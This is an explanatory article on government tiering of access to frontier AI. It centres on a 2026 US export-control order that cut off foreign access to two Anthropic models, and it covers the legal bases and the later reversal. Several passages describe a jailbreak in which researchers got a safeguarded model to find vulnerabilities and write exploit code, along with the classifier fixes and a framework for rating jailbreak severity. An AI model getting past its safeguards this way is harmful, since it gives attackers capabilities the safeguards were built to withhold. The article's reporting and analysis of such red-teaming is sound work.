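# Government-Imposed Tiers of Access to Frontier AI Models

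## What does it mean for a government to tier access to AI?

On 12 June 2026, the United States government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied by nationality rather than location, covering foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export-control powers on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

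The order created an access tier, which is a group of users who may use the same models or capabilities at the same time and on the same conditions. Companies have sorted their users into such groups for years. A government tiers access when it defines the groups itself, by an order or a rule, or when it presses a company to define them. Either way, someone must be able to refuse users access, and who can do that depends on how users get the model.

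### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer answers a question by running a long calculation with those numbers. If the model is closed, the file stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. Users send text to the server and receive an answer, but they never hold a copy of the model.

Access to a model usually passes through several parties before it reaches the end user. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the model and offers it through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon's cloud unit AWS, may sell access to the same model. A software firm builds an application that uses the model, such as a coding assistant or a help desk. The end user may not know which company's model the application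 uses.

A developer often has a contract with the software firm that builds on its model but not with the firm's end users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business customer use the models to power products for its own customers. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement grants a similar right and makes the business customer responsible for what end users do in its application.

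Every answer from a closed model requires a request to a server, so the operator can withdraw the model by refusing requests, without having to recall any copies. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. Late that day, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC, a British broadcaster. Any application that depended on one of the two models lost it at the same moment.

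Customers accept this possibility when they sign. Anthropic may suspend service, or end the contract immediately with notice, if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving a customer. It disclaims liability for losses that a suspension causes. OpenAI may suspend service when the law requires it, and promises to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, though it may skip the warning if necessary.

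A developer has less control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, than over a model it hosts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), which proposes tiers that public bodies would run, explains the difference. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke one customer's access or retire the model. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's help or knowledge. The developer can take down the download page, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have.

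### Five things a tier can vary

**Country of use.** OpenAI serves its API only in the countries and territories on a published list. Access depends on the user's physical location. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers who opened an account in a supported country that they may have trouble logging in while travelling in an unsupported one. OpenAI also blocks users whose payment method is from an unsupported country. The page doesn't mention citizenship.

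A government can tier access by the **nationality of the user**, as the June directive did. Traveling to another country or changing employers did not change a user's status under the directive.

**Identity or ownership of the organisation.** Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies controlled by owners in countries it does not support, wherever those companies operate. A tier can also list organisations individually or admit those of a single country. When the government lifted the June controls, it cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations but left access for the wider group of domestic and foreign partners to further talks with Anthropic, according to a summary of the company's statement by the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

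**Date of access.** Two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to the policy newsletter okhodjaev. Only about twenty vetted organisations could use the model from 26 June to 9 July 2026, and then everyone else got the same model. Staged release predates the government's interest in it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners.

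Two groups can get access on the same day but to different capabilities. The set of abilities switched on for a group is its capability profile. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that limit certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It launched Mythos 5 on the same day but kept it mostly for vetted organisations, DW reported.

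These criteria are independent. For example, a Brazilian programmer might live in Singapore and work for a firm there that is 60 percent owned by a company headquartered in China. The programmer would pass OpenAI's country test, because Singapore is on its list, but Anthropic's ownership rule would bar the employer. The June directive, while it was in force, would have barred the programmer because of nationality, whoever the employer was. If the Chinese parent had sold its stake, the ownership rule would no longer have barred the employer, but the directive would still have barred the programmer, even after a move to Texas.

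### Price plans and companies' own lists

Commercial plans can look similar to government tiers because some customers get the strongest model and a high request limit while others get neither, but these plans sort customers by payment. Anthropic charges business customers the rates on its pricing page and can change them on 30 days' notice. OpenAI sets limits on users, messages and throughput in its order forms and documentation. A customer who wants a higher plan can buy it, but a foreign national could not have paid to be exempt from the June directive's restriction.

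Companies' own country lists are more like government tiers, because they exclude people who are willing to pay. OpenAI lists the places where it supports its API and treats everywhere else as unsupported. The list omits China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. *Supported countries and territories*, on OpenAI's developer site, warns that customers can lose their accounts for using the service from an unlisted place or offering it there.

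A company decides which countries to put on its list of supported countries and, separately, how strictly to enforce that list. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block API traffic from China and gave no specific reason, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. As okhodjaev points out, China was already off the list and OpenAI changed the enforcement, though commentators often describe this as the moment when China was removed.

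Anthropic keeps its own list and added an ownership test in September 2025. It did so, according to *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), because companies from restricted countries kept reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products, including any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such jurisdictions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. It also feared distillation, which means training a rival model on an existing model's answers.

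The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic's rule covers subsidiaries as well as direct customers, and names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms it could affect. A lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called it the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Anthropic presented the rule as a change to its own terms of service, and no government had announced it.

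The law dictates some of these restrictions. OpenAI's agreement has a trade-law clause that bars customers from using the service in or for countries under a US embargo, or providing it to anyone on the government's lists of restricted parties. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* recorded this clause as still in place in August 2026. A separate clause limits customers and their end users to supported countries. Anthropic likewise has a clause on exports and sanctions and a separate policy on supported regions. These separate provisions would be unnecessary if the law alone determined the country lists.

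Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits thirteen countries that are on OpenAI's API list: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. Both companies are American and subject to the same sanctions and export rules, so those rules cannot explain the difference. The rules set a minimum of people and places that an American company must refuse, and each company decides for itself whether to refuse more. Neither publishes its reasons country by country, though Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks in general terms.

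The boundary between a company's tier and a government's is sometimes unclear. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which RUSI classes as one of the developers' own arrangements for cybersecurity researchers. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to a vetted group, but in that case the government had asked for the delay, and OpenAI told it who the recipients were. okhodjaev separates three relationships that commentators tend to conflate: a government negotiating with a domestic developer over a release, a company setting terms for foreign customers, and a state controlling what reaches another jurisdiction.

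### The vocabulary of export control

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations.

The permission takes the form of a **licence**, a document that authorises the transaction described in the application. The University of South Florida's *Export Controls*, a glossary for researchers, notes that a licence can cover a re-export or another regulated activity as well as an export. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the particulars of the transaction, starting with the item itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions to Export Licensing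 Requirements*.

**Export** has a wider meaning in these rules than in ordinary speech. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), it covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner, including email. It also covers some transfers within the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its office, the law treats that as an export to the person's country, called a **deemed export**. The deemed export rule covers source code, the program text that people write, but not object code, the translated version that machines run.

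The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, reproduced on the trade-law site CustomsMobile, defines an individual as a **foreign person** if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups. Green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum therefore count as US persons, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. People often use "foreign national", the phrase in the June directive, to mean the same thing as "foreign person".

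Under the Commerce Department's rules, a deemed export is treated as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Suppose an engineer was born in Iran, became a Canadian citizen and now works in Boston on a temporary visa. Showing this engineer controlled source code is an export to Canada. The separate American rules on weapons are stricter. Boston College notes that they count every country where the person has ever held citizenship, which would include Iran. Once the engineer has a green card, there is no deemed export under either set of rules.

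A **re-export** happens entirely abroad. The older wording of *§ 734.2* (2014) in the Code of Federal Regulations covers sending an item under American jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, and releasing American technology or software to a foreign national outside the United States. A firm in Munich that forwards controlled American software to its branch in Hanoi is re-exporting it, even though no American takes part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) later revised the definitions of re-export, export, release and foreign person, but American rules still apply to the item after it leaves the United States.

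An **is-informed letter** is a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs a licence, even if it needed none the day before. Most export controls, by contrast, appear in published regulations. The department may send these letters before a formal policy change. In 2022 it wrote to chip companies before publishing its October rule on chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). A company that receives a letter must look for warning signs in its dealings with the foreign customers concerned, apply for a licence before supplying them, or both, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024).

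Until 2026, such letters typically concerned chips or chipmaking equipment and particular buyers in China. The government did not publish its June letter to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act as the letter's most likely legal basis. It treats the power to inform a company privately as established, but describes an order covering every foreign national in the world as apparently unprecedented.

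## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two models in June 2026?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was the public version. Separate programs called safeguard classifiers inspected its requests and answers, and passed requests touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software, could use it.

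A jailbreak is a way to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden tasks, while a narrow one works for a particular task. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks. A report of some jailbreak was therefore likely eventually, and the dispute in June was about how serious the first one was.

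The government knew the launch was coming. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim, also from the company's side, that Anthropic notified the government several times and nobody objected.

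Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two sides also quarrelled over Glasswing's membership. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

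The White House first threatened export controls over a foreign Mythos partner a couple of weeks before the June directive, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Herrera and Nolan add that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Amazon's report and the letter of 12 June

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to give them information that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised it during a call already scheduled on another subject, and that officials then sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)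 cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

Government officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. Officials told Politico that they spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and that export controls were "a last resort". David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). People close to Anthropic deny this. They say that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.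 One of them told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

In both versions, the government wanted Fable 5 offline that afternoon, and Anthropic had not agreed when the letter came. Politico's sources say Amodei asked for more time and information, and argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

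The 5:21 p.m. letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, took effect immediately. By the company's timeline, it had a little over four hours between the first call and the binding order. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models remained available. The letter did not order a worldwide shutdown, but officials had asked for a shutdown a few hours earlier.

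### Whom the letter covered

News reports often described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, as Anthropic itself did. Lutnick's wording was broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That wording covers both places and people, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likewise distinguishes a restriction by territory from one by citizenship.

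The restriction therefore covered foreign nationals abroad under both halves of the phrase. The second half also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a student or an engineer on a temporary visa. Taken literally, the first half also covered American citizens abroad, such as one using Fable 5 from Paris, although Anthropic's statement did not mention this group.

The letter did not cover permanent residents living in the United States, because they do not count as foreign persons. Some early coverage got this wrong. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) described the order as limiting the models to US citizens, and Nolan described the barred group as including non-citizens working in the country. The definition of a foreign person also includes entities not incorporated in the United States, according to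 Harvard Law Review.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's own foreign staff got no exemption. An Anthropic researcher on a work visa needed a licence to use the model legally, even if they had helped to build it, but a colleague with a green card did not.

### The dispute over the flaw

Lutnick's stated worry was diversion, the export-control term for an item ending up with someone who should not have it. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The two reports are compatible because Lutnick invoked a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries but did not explain which of those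 uses the two models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review. He also did not explain why a concern about those countries justified requiring a licence for every country.

The public learned of the jailbreak from unnamed officials, Sacks's posts and Anthropic itself. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof", but the official didn't say what the agency had checked.

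The next day, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House had acted partly because it also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Nolan notes that the basis for this suspicion was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company. That denial is hard to reconcile with the earlier quarrel over the Korean firm, unless the spokesperson meant only the talks about the directive.

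The quarrel over Glasswing helps explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is a poor reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose users already worked without the cybersecurity safeguards that a jailbreak would bypass. But if officials had stopped trusting Anthropic's choice of partners, they had a reason to restrict both models.

Anthropic replied the same night, 12 June, in a statement that said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it said, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic thought that if recalling a model over such a finding became the general standard, new releases would halt across the industry.

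Anthropic published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its staff had tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had both found a flaw and written code showing how to exploit it, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic tested eight other models on that task, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one produced the same demonstration.

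Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy to use, but she argued that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including Moussouris and some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

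The public evidence favors Anthropic, mostly because the government offered so little. Anthropic named the models and tasks it used, so Amazon or the government could repeat the tests and dispute the results. Reporting on the episode includes no rebuttal from either, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials.

But Anthropic was testing its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and its post gives no success rates. The tests were also narrower than the concern officials raised. If weaker models can reproduce every example in Amazon's report, those examples were not dangerous, but an attacker using the same technique on harder targets might still have got more out of Fable 5 than a weaker model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, while officials say it exposed all of them. Only a wider set of tests could settle this, and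 neither side has published one.

### Two weeks of talks and a list of approved organisations

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. Two days later, there were reports of a possible deal for the two sides to write a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is serious.

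Members of the administration described Anthropic's conduct differently. A senior official had blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls. On 19 June, President Trump said that he did not see Anthropic as a national-security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" since the order, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

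On Friday 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, addressed to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. It allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick called them "trusted partners" and listed them in an annex. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use the model too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

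This largely replaced the nationality test for Mythos 5 with an employer test. An Indian citizen on a work visa could now use the model at a listed bank but not at an unlisted one. It also made compliance much easier, since Anthropic could give whole organisations access without checking anyone's nationality.

The table shows who needed a licence under the wording of the two letters. In practice, nobody could use either model between 12 and 26 June, because Anthropic had switched both off.

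| User | Either model, from 12 June | Mythos 5, from 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder, in the US | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign national in the US, employed by a listed organisation | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Foreign national in the US, employed elsewhere | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Foreign national employed by Anthropic | Licence needed | No licence needed |
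| Foreign organisation abroad, not on the list | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The first row describes only the export controls. Americans who needed no licence still needed Anthropic's approval to use Mythos 5, just as they had before the directive.

The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Oddly, Anthropic's foreign staff could now use Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards, while Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, still required a licence. If the government was mainly worried about Fable 5's jailbreak, this arrangement makes some sense, because officials could name the people who would have Mythos 5, but anyone who signed up would get Fable 5.

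### What changed before the models came back

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He announced the withdrawal on X, whereas the first two letters had become public through reporters. He wrote that the department had re-evaluated the risk of diversion and had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fox Business added that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

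Anthropic had made one documented technical change, training a new safeguard classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

The 99 percent figure applies only to that one technique, not to jailbreaks in general, and Anthropic repeated in the same post that it expected people to find more jailbreaks in Fable 5. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged both "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that Fable 5 had on the day the department restricted it.

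The product was somewhat more restricted when the public regained access, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often. Anthropic warned that some routine coding and debugging would fall back to the weaker model until it could refine the system.

There were also promises. In a letter to the company that Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models" and to work with the government, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. His letter of 26 June had already recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic set out its own list on 30 June:

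- Government testers will get earlier and wider access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They will get the safeguards as well, and can test both before broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and give the government computing capacity for testing.
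- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic described these as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation with the government on testing, so they did not all result from the directive. In its post, the company did not say which ones, if any, officials required before they would lift the controls. On 3 August, in a letter on the website of Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators asked what legal authority the administration relies on when it tells a company to modify a model or face an export control. They also asked how the administration will tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and what chance a company will have to present technical evidence.

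Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, including Amazon, had begun drafting their own framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It uses four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on the last two, because it was simple to use and the press had described it by mid-June. Its overall rating would therefore depend on how the criteria were weighted. Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

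Fable 5 returned on 1 July for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry had to wait for those platforms to re-enable it. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on the model until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits.

Not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access to it. No licence was required after 30 June, but Glasswing partners outside the approved American group, in the United States and abroad, still had to wait while Anthropic coordinated their access with the government.

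## Which laws let a government restrict who uses a model?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Froman notes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Officials who want to restrict access to a model have instead relied on export-control law, which is fairly easy to apply to chips and model files but much harder to apply to someone abroad who sends a question to a model on an American server.

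### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before it left office, the Biden administration published the first American scheme to sort the whole world into tiers for AI. Its official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but most people call it the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes:

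- Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips with almost no restrictions.
- Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying them.
- Every other country had a cap, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the US government.

The aim was to keep the largest computing clusters and the strongest models in the United States and allied countries while letting most ordinary trade continue. The caps also gave the US government leverage in negotiations.

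The rule controlled model weights as well as chips. It added entry 4E091 to the export-control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps). Nobody could store these weights in an arms-embargoed country. Elsewhere, companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could hold them under strict security conditions. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, even if it was above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time someone published a stronger open-weight model.

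The rule restricted who could possess a frontier model and where anyone could build the data centres to train one. It would not have stopped a customer in India from using an American model through an API.

India and Israel complained that they were not in the top group. That group also excluded Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe, so the rule treated members of the European Union differently. Middle-group countries could negotiate for more chips, but the rule described no way to move up a group. The Carnegie Endowment supported a tiered system in principle, but thought a clearer path upwards would reduce the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

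In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Bureau said it would publish a formal notice of rescission soon.

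That notice took eighteen months to appear. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026, when a new rule on chips removed most of it, including the entry for model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies two surviving parts, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older control on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

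Commerce still had a control on model weights in its regulations when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. It did not use that control, which would not have applied to ordinary API users in any case.

### The powers behind the June letter

The government did not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it still had its general powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. An agency normally publishes a draft and invites comments before making a new rule. With an is-informed letter, however, it can impose a licence requirement immediately, without either step, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

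Lutnick's letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One, a section of the 2018 act, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, covers diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for invoking section 744.22, but found no precedent for applying it worldwide.

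A more basic difficulty is that the department can require a licence only for the export, re-export or transfer of something the regulations cover. It therefore had to treat Fable 5 as a controlled item and treat letting a foreigner use it as an export.

### What was exported?

Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 why a program keeps crashing. The question goes to a server in the United States, which runs the model and sends back a few paragraphs. Rozenshtein considers whether the government might be controlling the weights, the answer, or access to the running model.

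The weights are the easiest to fit into the law because they are the technology itself. A company that sent them to Toronto would clearly be exporting something. But the weights stay on the server, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with them, not the engineer. Rozenshtein warns that this might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem, and would make foreign talent harder to recruit.

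A model's answer to a foreign user crosses the border. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item, and some software for breaking into computers is a controlled item. If the model explained to a foreign user how to build such software, the explanation might be controlled technology, and sending it would be an export. On this theory, the department doesn't need to show that the user received any part of the model.

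This theory covers only some of a model's answers, and it would rarely cover advice about a crashing program. To justify cutting off every foreigner, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, so its legal case would depend on the disputed jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not rely on this theory. The letter named the two models as the controlled items and did not mention their outputs or any controlled item that those outputs might help someone build. The Bureau has also said that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and an answer nobody has requested yet gives only potential access.

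The letter restricted access to the running model, which conflicts with the department's own past guidance. In 2009 the Bureau issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it issued two more opinions on remote access in 2011 and 2014. All three were still on its website in June 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under this guidance, a company could let foreigners use software on its American server without exporting anything, so long as they could not download the software and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

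A chat with Fable 5 appears to meet those conditions. The department could reply that a language model is unlike older hosted software because a rival can copy its abilities through distillation. Anthropic's complaints that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have done this would support that argument.

Harvard Law Review answers the government's argument with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers only source code, even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code. If the possibility of slow, imperfect reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a controlled release. Distillation may be more practical at scale than reconstructing source code, but the argument still seems stronger than the government's, because the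 letter covered all users and most of them aren't distilling anything.

It is also uncertain whether the model counts as a controlled item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before today's chatbots existed.

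Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, which Harvard Law Review calls "a plausible out". This argument fits awkwardly with the others, because Anthropic would be claiming both that the public already had the software and that users never received it.

Sanctions law would not have solved the government's problem. It applies to "transactions" as well as exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that law to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

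The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give Commerce clear authority over remote access to items that the regulations cover. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June, when Mayer Brown cited it as a sign that Commerce lacked this authority. The bill is fair evidence of that but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt rather than to create a new power. If the Senate has not passed the bill when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it became law, Commerce would have to show that a model is an item the regulations cover.

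The government had a reasonable argument for controlling certain answers to users in certain countries, but a weak one for controlling all foreign access. Commerce withdrew the letter before any court had ruled on either argument.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In November the government restricted remote access again, this time to computing power. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. A chip rule from January 2026 already required licence applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and required the chips' buyer to screen out unauthorised users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

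The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China.

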